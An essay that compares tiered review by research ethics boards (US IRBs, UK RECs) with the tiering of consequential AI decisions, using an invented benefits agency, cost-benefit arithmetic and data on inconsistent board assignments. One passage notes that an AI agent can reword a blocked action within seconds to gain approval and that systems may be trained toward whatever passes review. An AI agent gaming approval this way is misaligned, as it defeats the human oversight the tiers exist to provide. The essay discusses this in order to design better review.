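# Matching Scrutiny to Stakes: Tiered Review of Consequential AI Decisions and the Record of Research Ethics Boards

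## How tiered review works in research ethics and in AI

Tiered review concentrates limited scrutiny on the cases with the most at stake. A reviewing body sets up two or more levels of review, called tiers, each with its own entry criteria, reviewers and procedure. Someone first places each case in a tier, a step called tier assignment, and the tier determines how thoroughly the case is reviewed. Legislators, companies and public agencies now apply this method to consequential AI decisions, meaning outputs or actions of an AI system that can materially harm or benefit someone, such as ending a person's benefit payments or deleting a database.

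Ethics boards have used tiered review for decades. An ethics board is a committee that reviews research on people before it begins. Americans call it an institutional review board (IRB), and the British a research ethics committee (REC). The boards' experience is useful to anyone who designs or audits AI review, but only to the extent that the two settings are similar, and they differ in some respects.

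### Why reviewers sort cases first

Research ethics committees (RECs) use tiered review mainly to save reviewers' time. REC members are unpaid volunteers, and each committee holds ten full meetings a year, according to the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026). The Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026) reports that UK committees gave final opinions on 3,990 studies in 2025. Reviewers also dealt with 21,407 amendments to approved studies. Nearly 1,000 volunteers serve on the committees and a related advisory group. If every short questionnaire went to a full meeting, questionnaires would compete with trials of new drugs for time on the agenda. Under UK policy, proposals with no materially significant ethical issues therefore do not warrant a full meeting.

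American regulators reasoned in much the same way. According to *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* (Walch-Patterson, 2020), they aimed to reduce the burden on low-risk research and free up the boards' resources while still protecting the people studied.

The drawback of sorting is that someone has to classify each case before the review, with less information than the review would have produced. A case can be under-classified, into a lighter tier than the criteria require, or over-classified, into a heavier one. Over-classification wastes time, but the heavier tier's reviewers will probably notice it. Under-classification is harder to catch because fewer people, or nobody at all, will look at the case in the lighter tier.

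### The US and UK tiers

The American tiers come from the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects, whose current version dates from 2018. They depend largely on a threshold called minimal risk. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a study as minimal risk if the harm or discomfort it may cause is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A study can therefore exceed the threshold through either the probability or the magnitude of harm or discomfort.

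**Exempt** research falls outside most of the rules. The Common Rule has eight exempt categories, including ordinary classroom research, anonymous surveys, taste tests of food, and brief, harmless experiments such as having adults solve puzzles in a noisy room. Research can also be exempt for reasons other than low risk. One category covers federal projects that study changes to public benefit programmes, including changes in payment amounts, and its wording sets no limit on the risk to the people whose payments change. The responsible agency must list the project publicly before it starts. Some other exempt studies need "limited IRB review", which in most cases checks only their privacy safeguards.

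**Expedited** review is open to minor changes in approved studies and to studies on a list that HHS publishes, unless the reviewer finds that a listed study poses more than minimal risk. For example, the list's first entry, which Oregon State University's *Expedited review* reproduces, covers studies of drugs that need no investigational new drug application, but excludes studies that significantly increase the risks of using a marketed drug. The board's chair, or one or more experienced members the chair picks, can approve a study or require changes to it, but cannot reject it. A reviewer who wants to reject a study must escalate it, which means sending it to a heavier tier.

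**Full board** review takes place at a meeting. The board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A majority of the members, including a nonscientist, must attend, and a majority of those present must approve the study. The board then generally reviews the study again at least once a year, which expedited studies do not need by default. A study that poses only minimal risk also goes to the full board if it fits neither the exempt categories nor the expedited list.

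The UK has two main routes. A full REC meeting needs at least five members, including the chair and at least one lay member. Research that raises no material ethical issues can go to Proportionate Review instead. There a sub-committee of experienced expert and lay members considers it by email, by teleconference or in person, as the HRA explains to applicants. Official descriptions of this route differ in tone. HRA's *Proportionate Review* presents it as a lighter-touch review, while IRAS's *Ethical review (REC)*, a help page of the UK's online application system, presents it as just as rigorous as a full one. Both can be true if the sub-committee applies the same standard with fewer people. (In the UK, "expedited" review means something else: fast handling of urgent research, for example in a public health emergency.)

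Proportionate Review is quicker, taking a median of 20 days to reach an opinion in 2025, compared with 28 days for REC opinions on non-commercial studies and 29 days for those on commercial studies. The number of studies using this route fell from 1,738 in 2018 to 832 in 2022, but grew by 12.3% in 2025.

### One study on each route

Suppose a hospital team wants to give 300 adult outpatients a questionnaire about how they sleep. If the team records no names or codes that could identify anyone, the study is exempt in the US.

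Now suppose the team records names and adds questions about recreational drug use. A leak could cost a patient a job or lead to prosecution. The study can remain exempt only if the IRB's chair or a designee checks the privacy safeguards. Walch-Patterson notes that if the protocol contains too little about confidentiality, a reviewer could reasonably move the study to expedited review, or ask the team for more detail and keep it exempt. Suppose the team also asks half the patients to stop their prescribed sleeping pills for a month. The risk now probably exceeds that of daily life or a routine examination, so the full board meets to discuss the study and vote.

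In the UK, the team would start by answering yes/no questions in the HRA's online tool. These cover whether the study involves adults who lack the capacity to consent, prisoners, extra exposure to radiation, or a change or delay in patients' standard treatment. A yes to any of these means full review, as does funding from the US health department, even though that has nothing to do with harm to participants. The version of the study that takes patients off their pills goes to full review because it changes their treatment. The tool should indicate Proportionate Review for the anonymous sleep questionnaire, but staff check after submission that this route is suitable, and the sub-committee can still refer the study to a full meeting.

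The questions about drug use show how much the level of review depends on the entry criteria. An anonymous survey on drug use is exempt in the US, where the test is whether anyone can identify the respondents. The UK tool's guidance lists recreational drug use among topics that people often consider highly sensitive, and answering yes to the sensitivity question leads to full review, although applicants may take anonymity into account. The same questionnaire could skip board review in the US and go before a full committee in the UK, even if reviewers in both countries applied their rules correctly.

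### Three places where AI review is tiered

Tiers appear in AI governance at three levels, and the unit under review shrinks from one to the next.

Laws apply tiers to whole classes of AI systems. The EU's AI Act, for instance, classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including decisions on eligibility for public benefits, and requires providers to design systems for those uses so that people can oversee them and override their output.

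Organisations sort proposed uses of AI before adopting them. A hospital might let a department start using transcription software after one reviewer reads a short form, but send a tool that ranks patients for intensive care to a committee of clinicians, lawyers and patient representatives. This is the kind of AI review most like an ethics board's, because an applicant seeking approval submits a written proposal to a committee.

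Operators of software agents sort individual actions by how much review they need. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files or running commands, and its operator can make it stop and ask a person first. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where coding agents help scientists run large computations. By default, an agent can read logs, look up documentation, and change files in the user's own project without asking. The user must confirm any changes outside the project. The user must also confirm every submission of a computation, even after switching off confirmation for routine commands.

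Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and prompts the user only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a more general scheme, in which software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a low-risk list, and passes everything else to a person. Where an action belongs depends on whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has five permission levels, ranging from prompting for everything dangerous to never prompting.

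Like the ethics-board tiers, that scheme sends unforeseen cases to the heavier tier by default. An agent's action that matches neither list goes to a person, a minimal-risk American study that fits no category goes to the full board, and a British applicant who selects "other types of research" gets a full committee review. This default is safe, but it is practical only while unforeseen cases are rare.

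### A running example

We can put numbers on the choices by imagining a benefits agency that uses AI to decide on people's payments. All its figures are invented.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Routine renewals | 9,000 a month |
| Payment reductions | 900 a month |
| Terminations | 100 a month |
| Review time of five caseworkers together | 600 hours a month |
| Panel review of one decision | 1.5 person-hours |
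| Single review (one caseworker) | 20 minutes |
| Audit check | 10 minutes |

The agency cannot treat its 10,000 decisions alike. Spread evenly, 600 hours would allow 3.6 minutes per decision, little more than a third of the time an audit check takes. Having one caseworker review each decision would take about 3,333 hours a month, and having a panel review each one would take 15,000.

Sorting cases by type of decision fits the work into the hours the caseworkers have. Panel review of all 100 terminations takes 150 hours, and single review of all 900 reductions takes 300. The remaining 150 hours allow 900 audit checks, enough for one renewal in ten. The other 8,100 renewals each month take effect without human review. Whether that is acceptable depends heavily on whether the cases labelled as renewals really are routine. If the system mislabels a cut in payments as a renewal, the chance that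 a person checks it falls from 100% to 10%.

### How far the ethics-board record applies to AI

**Volume.** The invented agency makes 120,000 decisions a year, about thirty times the number of studies on which all the UK's committees gave a final opinion in 2025. An AI agent that asks permission for single actions can add many more requests. If ethics boards struggle with their load, AI review that relies on people should struggle at least as much. But the boards' staffing levels are a poor guide to how many reviewers an AI operator needs, because the operator can have software clear most of the light tier at almost no cost per case.

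An ethics committee that is unsure has time to ask questions. For UK studies other than drug trials, HRA's *The approvals process for non-CTIMPs* sets out that a sponsor has up to 60 days to answer, and the committee then has 10 days to decide. An AI agent waiting for permission to run a command does nothing until someone answers, and the reviewer is under pressure to decide from whatever is on the screen. Remedies that take deliberation, such as requesting more information or holding a second meeting, are therefore hard to use when approving single actions. They suit the agency's terminations better, provided the agency keeps paying people while it deliberates.

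Boards rarely see the same study twice, while the agency sees thousands of similar renewals every month. UK policy also limits each proposal to one committee, apart from appeals and cases where the law requires more, so nobody ordinarily learns whether another committee would have handled it differently. The agency can test a new sorting rule on old cases, compare the results with caseworkers' judgments and correct the rule before using it. This weakens the inference from boards to AI, since disagreement among committees is not good evidence that a well-tested rule will be just as inconsistent. But repetition also makes some errors worse, because a faulty rule misplaces every decision of the same type until someone notices, whereas a board that misreads a criterion misplaces studies one at a time.

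**Observable outcomes.** RECs take the information in an application on trust and do not verify it. They can ask for progress reports, but the sponsor is responsible for how the study runs. A rejected study produces no outcome, so the committee cannot find out whether it was too cautious. AI operators can often do better, because they can log each action and test their controls against known attacks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that RTBAS, a research system that requests approval according to estimated risk, stopped all the targeted attacks in its tests with a 2% loss in usefulness. Where such tests exist, they are better evidence than anything from ethics boards. But some outcomes remain hidden in AI as well. A person whose payments wrongly stop may never appeal, and an agency that counts only appeals will overestimate the accuracy of its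 terminations. The boards' experience remains relevant to such decisions.

In both fields, those under review can learn the criteria. The HRA publishes its routing questions, so a researcher can see in advance which answers lead to a full committee and can change the study, or only its description. But each attempt is slow, and staff check the route after submission. AI developers can try variations much faster. They may also unintentionally train a system toward whatever gets approved, and an agent can propose a reworded version of a blocked action within seconds. If researchers drift or steer toward lighter review even when feedback is slow, there is reason to expect more of this in AI. This difference also strengthens the warning, but does not show how large the effect would be.

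The ethics-board record is therefore more useful for some kinds of AI review than for others. It is probably the best evidence available on how an organisation should review proposed uses, where a committee reads a modest number of written proposals and has to interpret criteria stated in words. It is least useful for approving single agent actions, where operators can run direct tests. The benefits agency falls between the two. Its 100 terminations a month are serious and few enough to discuss one by one, as a board would, while its 9,000 renewals are more like an agent's stream of routine commands.

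## Defining stakes and drawing the lines between tiers

The benefits agency sorted its cases by type. It sent terminations to a panel and reductions to one caseworker, and left most renewals unreviewed. That order seems sensible, but the agency still has to decide where the lines between tiers should fall and whether a panel is worth its extra cost. To do so, it has to define stakes and compare them with the cost of a review.

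### What the stakes of a decision consist of

Five properties of a decision matter most.

| Property | What it measures | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm one wrong decision does | A wrongly ended payment can cost a family its home, while a small slip in a renewal costs a few dollars |
| Probability | How often the decision is wrong | The system may err more often on irregular incomes than on fixed pensions |
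| Reversibility | How fully and how soon someone can undo the harm | The agency can repay missing money but cannot undo an eviction |
| Number affected | How many people one decision reaches | A termination affects one household, while a change to the payment formula affects every claimant |
| Ability to contest | Whether the person learns of the decision, understands it and can get it changed | A claimant who cannot read the letter is unlikely to appeal |

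Existing schemes select different factors from this list. The American minimal-risk threshold combines severity and probability, and the scheme for AI agents described earlier uses reversibility and damage. Article 7 of the EU's AI Act has a longer list of factors, which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, must weigh before it adds a use of AI to the high-risk class. They include the intensity of the harm, whether it could reach many people or fall mainly on one group, whether people can opt out, how much power the AI's operator has over them, and whether the harm is reversible. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission must also consider what redress existing law offers, but it has to ignore claims for damages, so the chance to sue for compensation does not lower the stakes.

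The ability to contest a decision needs particular care, because it varies more between people than between decisions. If the agency relaxes its review because claimants can appeal, those least able to appeal lose the most protection.

### Lists of categories and case-by-case judgement

A designer can turn these properties into entry criteria by listing categories or by asking someone to judge each case. The American expedited list and the British yes/no questions are lists, while the UK's underlying test, whether a study raises material ethical issues, requires judgement.

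Lists are predictable. An applicant can look up the tier in advance, software can apply the criteria, and an auditor can check whether they were applied correctly. But whoever writes a list has to foresee the cases. Suppose the agency cuts a claimant's payment by $60 a month, leaving them just short of the rent. The agency's list treats this like any other reduction, so one caseworker spends 20 minutes on it. A caseworker free to judge the stakes might notice the rent shortfall and send the case to the panel, but another with the same freedom might read the same file and not send it.

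The two methods can be combined if the list sets the lowest permissible tier and staff can use their judgement only to raise it. The agency would keep the predictability of its three categories, and a caseworker who noticed the rent could still move the case to a higher tier. Cautious staff may send too many cases upward, but that error is easier to see than under-classification. Renewals that no person looks at would still depend on the list being right.

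### When a review is worth its cost

Whichever method the agency uses, it must decide how much scrutiny each category deserves. It can derive a simple rule by comparing the expected loss with and without a review.

Let *p* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *h* the harm in dollars from one wrong decision, *c* the chance that a reviewer catches and corrects an error, and *k* the cost of the review. Without review, each decision carries an expected loss of *p* × *h*. With review, the errors that slip through still cause a loss of *p* × *h* × (1 − *c*), and the agency also pays *k*. Review is the cheaper option when

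*p* × *h* × *c* > *k*

A review is worth doing when the error rate, times the harm from an error, times the chance that the review catches it, exceeds the cost of the review.

Suppose an hour of a caseworker's time costs $45. A single review of 20 minutes then costs $15, and a panel review of 1.5 person-hours costs $67.50. The agency and the other figures in this table are also invented.

| Decision and reviewer | Error rate | Harm per error | Chance of catching | Harm averted per case | Cost of review | Net gain |
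|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal, one caseworker | 1% | $50 | 50% | $0.25 | $15.00 | −$14.75 |
| Reduction, one caseworker | 4% | $1,000 | 50% | $20.00 | $15.00 | $5.00 |
| Termination, one caseworker | 4% | $8,000 | 50% | $160.00 | $15.00 | $145.00 |
| Termination, panel | 4% | $8,000 | 70% | $224.00 | $67.50 | $156.50 |

Reviewing every renewal would cost the agency $135,000 a month and avert only $2,250 of harm. Even the 10-minute audit check, at $7.50, could avert at most 50 cents per renewal. The agency must therefore have a reason for checking one renewal in ten other than the errors in those files, such as the chance of finding a faulty rule that would otherwise cause the same error every month.

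For terminations, the panel should be compared with a single caseworker rather than with no review, because a caseworker delivers most of the panel's benefit for less than a quarter of its cost. The panel catches another 20% of errors, worth $64 per case, and costs another $52.50, for a net gain of $11.50. In general, a heavier tier is worth having when *p* × *h* times the improvement in the catch rate exceeds the increase in cost.

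The 70% figure is cautious. Two caseworkers who each independently caught half the errors would together catch 75%. A panel would catch only 70% if its members often overlooked the same errors.

### How small changes move the line

We can trust the result for renewals much more than the result for reductions. Harm or error rates for renewals would have to be 60 times higher before single review broke even. The case for reviewing reductions disappears if the error rate falls from 4% to 3%, or if a review takes 27 minutes instead of 20.

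The agency would struggle to tell which side of that line it is on. Even if it checked all 900 of a month's reductions, recognised every error and found that 4% were wrong, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.7% to 5.3%.

The choice between a panel and a single caseworker is also easily reversed. At an error rate of 3%, the single caseworker nets $105 and the panel $100.50. Appeals could also change the answer. If half of the people whose payments were wrongly stopped got everything back promptly, the average harm per error would drop to $4,000. The panel would then net $44.50 and the single caseworker $65.

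The simple rule does not account for reviewers' mistakes. Of every 100 reductions, 96 are correct. If caseworkers wrongly reversed just one in 200 of those, and each error cost the agency $1,000, the average loss would be $4.80 per case, nearly all of the $5 gain.

Finally, the agency should price an hour of staff time at $45 only while it has hours to spare. When it runs short, it should compare how much harm an hour averts in each use. An hour spent reviewing reductions averts $60 of harm, while an extra hour spent upgrading terminations from a single caseworker to a panel averts about $55. An agency that was short of staff and followed this arithmetic would therefore give up its panels first, leaving people who are about to lose their whole income with a single reviewer. Many people would object to that, probably because of something the calculation leaves out.

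### What the rule leaves out

**Rights.** Schaefer, in *Proportionality in Health Research Regulation*, notes that research rules have purposes beyond weighing harms against benefits. Informed consent, for instance, helps people avoid risks they dislike, but it also respects their authority over their own lives. A researcher who uses someone's data without permission wrongs that person even if nothing bad follows. Similarly, a claimant may be entitled to have a person consider the case before the agency ends the payments, whether or not the review averts $67.50 of harm. Schaefer doubts that any formula can trade such interests against money and delay, because they are different kinds of things.

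**Distribution.** An average error rate of 4% could mean a rate of 2% for four-fifths of claimants and 12% for the rest. Reviewing a reduction averts $10 of harm for the larger group and $60 for the smaller one, so the $15 review is worth its cost only for the smaller group. Separate estimates for each group would show this, but the rule would still give no weight to the unfairness itself or to the greater damage that losing $1,000 does to someone with no savings.

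**Rare catastrophes.** Suppose a type of decision carries a tiny chance of causing $10 million of harm, say by corrupting a whole city's payment records, and a reviewer would catch half of such errors. Review at $15 per decision is clearly worthwhile if the chance is one in 100,000, because it averts an average of $50 of harm per decision, but not if the chance is one in a million, because it then averts only $5. At 120,000 decisions a year, the agency would expect to see the rarer event about once in eight years, so it cannot tell from its own records which figure is right. It makes more sense to put decisions that could cause this much harm in the heavy tier from the start, whatever their average harm appears to be.

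*k* should also include the harm that review does by delaying decisions. Edinburgh Law School's *Proportionality in health research* (2021), a policy brief, criticises ethics committees for looking mostly at the risk of doing research and rarely at the risk of not doing it. Similarly, caseworkers do harm when they hold up a payment increase to check it.

Despite these gaps, the calculation is useful for exposing waste, as with renewals, and for showing which assumptions a decision depends on. But it is a poor basis for withdrawing a protection that people hold as a right. Where no formula settles the matter, Schaefer recommends that regulators justify each rule rigorously, be open about their reasons and involve the people it affects. The agency might therefore guarantee a panel for every termination as a matter of policy, and use the calculation to allocate the remaining hours.

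### Hunter's objection: nobody can know the risk before the review

An agency that applies the rule needs an error rate and a harm figure before anyone has reviewed the case. Hunter (2007) argued in *Proportional ethical review and the identification of ethical issues* that research ethics has no reliable way to get such information in advance. If only a full committee can identify a study's risks, nobody can safely decide which studies don't need one.

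Hunter, who sat on two ethics committees in Northern Ireland, was responding to a plan for the UK's National Health Service. Under the plan, a coordinator would read each application and pass the ones that seemed unproblematic to a senior coordinator. If the senior coordinator agreed, a national adviser would do a final check and could approve the study alone. Clinical trials and some other types of research would go to a committee automatically.

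Hunter raises four concerns about relying on a single reviewer. One person is unlikely to understand the methods of every kind of study. Individual readers also overlook things, and Hunter describes reading applications that seemed uncontroversial until another member pointed out a serious problem at the meeting. A reviewer's moral outlook also affects what they look for. Someone who cares most about consequences will look for risks to participants, while someone who cares most about duties will look at the quality of consent. Finally, research is uncertain. In the trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London, six volunteers suffered multiple organ failure after taking a drug, a danger that animal tests had not shown. Hunter accepts that a committee may not prevent such harm either, but thinks it has the best chance.

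Hunter relies on Condorcet's jury theorem for this last point. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and the members err independently, a majority vote is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 75% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time in a group of three and 93% of the time in a group of seven.

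The theorem probably overstates what a committee adds. Members read the same application, often share a professional background and influence one another in discussion, so their errors are not independent. Hunter's point about overlooked problems seems stronger because it does not require a majority to see a problem, since one member who sees it can tell the others. If five members each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 83%.

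Hunter concludes that all research on people should go to a properly constituted committee, and that researchers should submit a project when in doubt. But this policy also involves sorting, since someone must first recognise that a project might count as research.

### Can a quick look route cases well enough?

One reply to Hunter is that a screener has an easier job than a committee. The screener only has to notice one problem to send a study on to the committee, and does not have to find the others or decide whether the risks are acceptable.

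There is some evidence on how well individuals do this. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* describes officers who read 100 applications before a committee considered them. They found an average of 3.2 issues in applications that later received a favourable opinion, 4.9 in those given a provisional one and 6.9 in those turned down. So a single reader's assessment helps predict the committee's verdict. It is less clear whether it predicts the verdict well enough to route individual studies. The officers found issues in 87 of the 100 applications, so sending every application with an issue to a committee would have saved the committees little work. The averages also do not show how much the groups overlapped, and only 11 applications were turned down. Nor does agreement with the committee's verdict show that the officers would have caught the hidden problems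 that worry Hunter.

Another weakness in Hunter's argument is that it compares a screener with a committee that has time to read everything properly. Suppose a committee receives 1,000 proposals, 50 of which contain a serious problem, and under this load it catches 40 of the 50. If a screener instead sends it 45 of the problematic proposals along with 100 harmless ones, the screener has missed five, as Hunter predicts. But the committee now has almost seven times as long for each proposal, and if it catches at least 41 of the 45, participants are better protected than before. Tiering improves protection when the extra attention in the heavy tier lets the committee catch more additional problems than it loses to screening. The real figures would have to be measured, and Hunter's argument does not include them.

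Hunter acknowledges that efficiency gains might outweigh the losses but leaves that debate for another paper, adding that the trade would be hard to defend to a participant who came to harm. That is true, but a participant in a trial that an overloaded committee read too quickly would have a similar complaint. Schaefer accepts that full boards are more likely to catch ethical failings, but sees little reason to give low-risk studies the extra scrutiny, because correcting a failing in them does participants relatively little good.

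Another reply is that the first assignment need not be final, because later reviewers can escalate a case. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* describes a staged process of this kind in the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethics issues. For European Research Council grants, staff generally pre-screened the proposals that raised no immediate issue to see whether they needed a full screening. At least two outside experts did the screening, and serious or complex cases could go on to a deeper assessment.

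Escalation also helps when risks emerge during a study, since even the most thorough review by a full committee at the start will miss some of them. UK regulators and researchers told the Edinburgh Law School team that a study's perceived risk changes as knowledge accumulates, so the team recommends reconsidering proportionality throughout the study.

But escalation only helps when someone is checking the decisions, and nobody reads most of the agency's renewals. It also comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. Escalation is therefore a reasonable safeguard for a renewal error that the agency can fix by repaying the money next month, but a weak one for a termination that leads to an eviction.

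Hunter shows that sorting lets some serious cases through, but not that reviewing everything in full would protect people better. The objection is strongest for novel proposals, such as a hospital's plan to use AI in an untried way, because there is no past error rate and a single reader may overlook what matters. It seems wise to have at least two people with different backgrounds assign the tier for these proposals, and to choose the heavier tier if either has doubts. The objection is much weaker for renewals, because the agency can estimate their error rate by checking a sample.

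### How the EU draws its line

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their purpose, relying mainly on a list. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in either of two ways.

The product route covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, if the product must undergo a third-party assessment before sale. Medical devices are an example. The Commission interprets this route broadly in draft guidelines. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's summary, software that times a lift's doors could count as a safety component even if its purpose is efficiency, because a malfunction could injure someone. A smart thermostat would not count if its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills.

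The other route covers uses listed in Annex III, which has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Public benefits come under essential services, so the agency's system would very probably be high-risk if it operated in the EU. A provider can declare that a listed system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people.

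Because the list refers to uses, a system's classification depends largely on how the provider describes it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is meant to make it harder for providers to avoid the high-risk class by choosing a convenient description. If a company presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the assistant's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's marketing promotes them. Customers can also change a system's class. If the agency bought software for drafting letters and then used it to decide whose payments to stop, it could take on the legal obligations of a provider.

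The Act's list can miss harmful uses, as any list can, and annual review only partly fixes this. The Commission must review the listed uses every year and can add new ones, but only if they fall within the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as the uses already listed. Covering a harmful use outside those areas would require new legislation.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for the product route, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that one standard had appeared that month and the others were still in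 development. Systems already in use before the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The guidelines are late too. The Act required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. Consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but as of early December only the draft appears to be public. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

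The EU's classification applies to the system as a whole, so a $50 renewal error and an $8,000 termination error would both come from a high-risk system. The agency would have to meet the Act's requirements, including human oversight, for all 10,000 monthly decisions, and would still have to decide for itself which of them a person should read.

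## Assigning cases to tiers consistently

Once the agency has written its entry criteria, caseworkers have to apply them to each case. They can disagree with one another, so that a claimant's tier depends on who opened the file. They can also depart from the written criteria, even when they all agree.

The agency's sorting software follows fixed rules, so it always puts identical cases in the same tier, but it can still depart from the criteria by putting the same type of case in the wrong tier every month. The agency can measure disagreement by giving the same cases to several assigners, but to measure departure from the criteria, it also needs a correct answer for each case.

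If the criteria allow only one tier for a case and people assign it to different tiers, at least one of them has made an error. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the tier is correct, because everyone may have misread the criteria in the same way.

### One study, many boards

American research teams that work at several sites have often had to submit the same protocol to the board at each site, which is an unplanned test of whether boards agree. *Medical students as human subjects in educational research* (Sarpel, Hopkins and colleagues, 2013) describes how boards reviewed the WISE trial, in which students at seven medical schools used online lessons about surgery and took tests on them. One board required full review, four expedited the study and two exempted it.

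Each choice is understandable. The trial compared ways of teaching, so it fits the exempt category for ordinary classroom research fairly well. But a board might worry that students feel unable to refuse a request from their own school, or that the trial takes time from their studies. Participation took about three hours on average. The 35 students who joined focus groups afterwards generally saw little risk, and most were baffled or amused by the idea that they were vulnerable.

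The seven boards decided in slightly different circumstances. New York University, which ran the trial, went first and gave it full review, so the other six boards received a protocol that a full board had already approved. That may have made a lighter tier easier to justify. Even so, those six disagreed about which lighter tier applied, with four choosing expedited review and two choosing exemption. Sarpel and colleagues also cite an earlier education trial by Dyrbye and colleagues, which four medical schools expedited and two sent to a full board.

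*A survey of IRB process in 68 U.S. hospitals* (Larson, Bratts and colleagues, 2004) offers a much larger comparison. The hospitals had all reviewed the same study, which surveyed intensive-care nurses about working conditions and combined their answers with discharge records and staffing data. Of the 68 hospitals, 61.8% gave the study expedited review. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*, a Relias Media article based partly on an interview with Larson, adds that 14 hospitals treated it as exempt and 12 required full review. Larson's group believed that expedited review was correct under the federal criteria. If so, 14 hospitals classified the study too low and 12 too high.

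Expedited review, though a lighter tier than full board review, took longer on average. Approval took an average of 10.8 days for exempt review, 54.8 for expedited and 47.1 for full board, with a range of one to 303 days overall. The median was also longer for expedited review (30 days) than for full review (25), so a few extreme delays do not explain the difference. Marjorie Speers, who then headed an organisation that accredits ethics programmes, suggested to Relias Media that a few people may have been handling all the expedited reviews, or that individuals felt less confident deciding alone than as part of a board.

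*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes a study of 14 hospitals in which boards agreed more often. Nurses in the study used pocket cards to record everyday breakdowns in hospital operations. Twelve hospitals obtained expedited approval, and two sent the study to a full board. Approval took an average of 14 working days. One of the 12 accepted the approval of the coordinating university in Texas.

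The last column of this table gives the chance that two sites picked at random from the same study chose the same tier.

| Study | Sites | Exempt | Expedited | Full board | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarpel and colleagues | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 33% |
| Larson and colleagues | 68 | 14 | 42 | 12 | 45% |
| Patel and colleagues | 14 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 74% |

Patel and colleagues credit the similarity partly to the nature of their study and partly to a kit they sent to every hospital. The kit contained a standard protocol, a consent form and answers for the application, all based on the version the Texas board had already expedited. This seems plausible, since boards that read different descriptions of a study have an extra reason to disagree. But the study had no comparison group without the kit. The shared wording may also have led the other boards to follow the Texas board's judgement,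 which would raise agreement without making the tier any more correct.

### How much to read into the disagreement

If only one tier was right for each study, at least three of the seven boards in the WISE trial and at least 26 of the 68 hospitals chose the wrong one. But American rules permit expedited review without requiring it, so a board that sends an eligible study to a full meeting breaks no rule, though it spends more time than necessary.

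These studies probably overstate how often boards disagree in ordinary work. Each figure comes from a single protocol, and research on students or hospital staff tends to fall close to the boundaries between tiers. Researchers are also more likely to write about the approval process when it goes badly. Larson's group, for example, decided to compare the hospitals after running into difficulties with them. Still, *Variations among Institutional Review Board reviews* (Dziak, Anderson and colleagues, 2005) also found that the type of review varied across the 15 sites of a health services study, where approval took between 5 and 172 days.

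Some people defend the variation because boards reflect local values and populations. Harvard Medical School's *Ethics Outside the Box* disputes this, because boards in the same locality also vary widely. According to Speers, some variation is necessary because institutions serve different patients, but differences over whether a study is exempt or expedited can be reduced, since they mostly come from how boards interpret the regulations and what they are comfortable doing.

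The defence is even weaker inside a single organisation. The agency's five caseworkers apply the same criteria to claimants of the same programme, so a claimant has good reason to object if the tier depends on which caseworker handles the case.

### Departures from the written criteria

None of these comparisons had an independent answer key. Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020) came closer to having one in *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, which examined 313 approved protocols from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). They worked out the right tier for each protocol using decision charts from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal office that oversees the boards. The charts are chains of yes/no questions. The first questions are whether the activity is a systematic investigation meant to produce general knowledge and whether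 it involves information about living people.

| Tier the boards used | Protocols | Agreement with the charts |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | 140 | 97.8% |
| Expedited | 113 | 93.8% |
| Exempt | 60 | 75% |

Agreement across all three tiers was about 92%, but that figure alone would have hidden the problem in the exempt tier, where 15 of the 60 protocols did not match the charts. Ten of the 15 needed board review, six of them expedited review and four review by a full board. The other five mismatches were less serious because those protocols did not need board review.

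The percentages also reflect different kinds of error. A mismatch at the full board, the heaviest tier, can only mean that a protocol got more review than it required, while a mismatch in the exempt tier can mean that participants went without a review that the rules guaranteed them. Hall and colleagues note that starting non-exempt research without a board's approval counts as serious noncompliance, and conclude that exempt protocols need more scrutiny.

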